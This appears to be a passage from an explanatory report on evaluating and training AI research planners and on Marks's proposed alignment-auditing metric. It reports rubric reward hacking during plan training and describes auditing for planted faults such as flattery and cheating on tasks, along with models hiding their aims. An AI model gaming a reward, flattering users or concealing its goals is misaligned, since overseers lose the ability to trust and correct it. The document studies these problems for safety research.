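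Those figures imply that Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. In each of these pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to choose the more direct answer, even though the researchers' rubric in their instructions said not to focus on directness. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of the gap between models and experts may come from a bias that developers could fix.

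In the recorded discussions, 23% of the experts' disagreements came from misread or confusing text. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Careful reading would clear up the misunderstandings, and experiments could settle some of the factual disputes. But two researchers who value novelty differently can disagree about a proposal without either making a mistake.

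The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise agreement, although conference reviewers often disagree about finished papers too.

Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so a model that matched the experts perfectly could still share their mistakes. A larger benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has a similar limitation. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with reviewers' soundness scores. Those scores are also opinions, and the reviewers gave them to whole papers, which may have had flaws that weren't in the proposals.

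### Rubrics from published papers

Models can also learn to write better research plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took the training material for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* from published papers, including 6,872 in machine learning. For each paper, a language model wrote up to three research goals, each with 15 criteria that a good plan should meet. A second model cut each list to ten criteria and chose the best goal.

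The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans for these goals, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Only the judge could see the criteria. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. A plan could earn at most one point for meeting all ten criteria, and it lost one point if it ran over 750 words.

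For each of 100 goals, three machine learning experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. They also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. The trained model won 77% of the comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

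The judge apparently did not detect that the plans were becoming less feasible. During training, its scores for cost and effort improved while those from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, got worse. The two models' overall scores also diverged after about 120 steps, when the plans began to include more unnecessary detail. This is a mild form of the rubric reward hacking seen in medical chatbots, and Goel and colleagues avoided the worst of it by using the checkpoint from step 100.

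When three stronger models graded the plans against the criteria, the trained models' average scores were 12–22% higher than the untrained model's. The same three models disagreed when they compared the plans directly, following instructions like those given to the experts. The table shows how often each chose the trained model's plan.

| Source of the research goals | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
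|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| New preprints in eight fields | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medical papers | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Claude 4 Sonnet usually preferred the untrained model's plans in the last two rows, even though Goel and colleagues had stopped training at the point where the rubric marks it gave were best. Its preferences may not deserve much weight, since on machine-learning plans it agreed with the majority of experts only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5-Thinking. But no experts compared the medical or preprint plans, so it isn't clear whether training improved them.

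A similar method could produce rubrics from safety papers, but the rubrics would inherit the papers' assumptions. One of the machine-learning rubrics requires that a plan imitate the way people learn tools by trial and error, presumably because the original paper did. A plan that solved the problem another way would lose credit. If most safety papers relied on the same mistaken idea about how dangerous models behave, new plans could earn credit for repeating it.

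### Would a progress metric help?

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a measure that depends less on opinion. It applies to *alignment auditing*, in which researchers search a model for faults such as flattering users or cheating on tasks. To test an auditing method, researchers first train a fault into a model. An AI agent that isn't told about the fault then investigates the model many times with different sets of tools, and the researchers record how often it finds the fault. Marks wants auditing researchers to build tools that raise this success rate on a standard set of test models.

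The argument for such a metric is that alignment researchers can't easily tell what is working. They argue about which approaches are promising, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent people end up setting the direction. Researchers who design model architectures have less trouble because they agree on a measure of how well a model predicts text. They could cheat on this measure, but Marks thinks that matters little in practice. Marks also thinks solving a problem that nobody else can solve is good evidence of real understanding, as when physicists built the atomic bomb.

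In a reply to Marks, Richard Ngo argued that bad metrics are worse than none because they lead researchers astray. He argued that the greatest advances introduce new concepts, and that predicting which open problems natural selection or special relativity would solve was about as hard as inventing the theories. If physicists after Galileo had organized their field around a number, Ngo thinks, they would have lost most of the progress that followed. He thinks it is healthy for researchers in a young field to disagree and be unsure what to work on. He wants them to test their own explanations against reality, which gives far more feedback than a score someone else designed.

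Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than none, but replies that Ngo's argument would count against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a number. On this view, critics should explain what is wrong with this particular metric, as other commenters did. Ryan Greenblatt, who found the proposal reasonable overall, worried that the test models would differ too much from the most dangerous ones. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so behavioral tests work unusually well on them. Fabien Roger expected most methods to succeed nearly always on some test models and almost never on others. If so, the average success rate would depend heavily on which faults the designers had included.

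Marks also listed problems with the metric. In August 2025 only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and it had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build. Tools might also become good at finding only the faults that researchers plant. Marks therefore suggested testing whether agents can find faults that arose by accident, such as the flattery in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

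Comparing how well auditing tools find planted and accidental faults would be a good test of the dispute over auditing. If tools that found more planted faults also found more accidental ones, the case for the metric would be much stronger. If years of work improved only the results on planted faults, Greenblatt's worry would be justified. Testing Ngo's broader objection requires different evidence, such as whether ideas that researchers later considered important raised the score when they first appeared. If most did not, a field that followed the score would probably have neglected them.

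Ngo's alternative may suit human researchers, but it doesn't specify what a developer should reward when training an AI researcher. The TASTE results suggest that experts' scores after a few minutes of reading would be a very noisy reward. An auditing score covers much less of safety research, but it can be checked against a fault that was planted deliberately, so it is a better training signal, at least for finding faults. Someone would still have to judge whether an AI auditor that finds planted faults would also find the ones that matter in a more powerful model.
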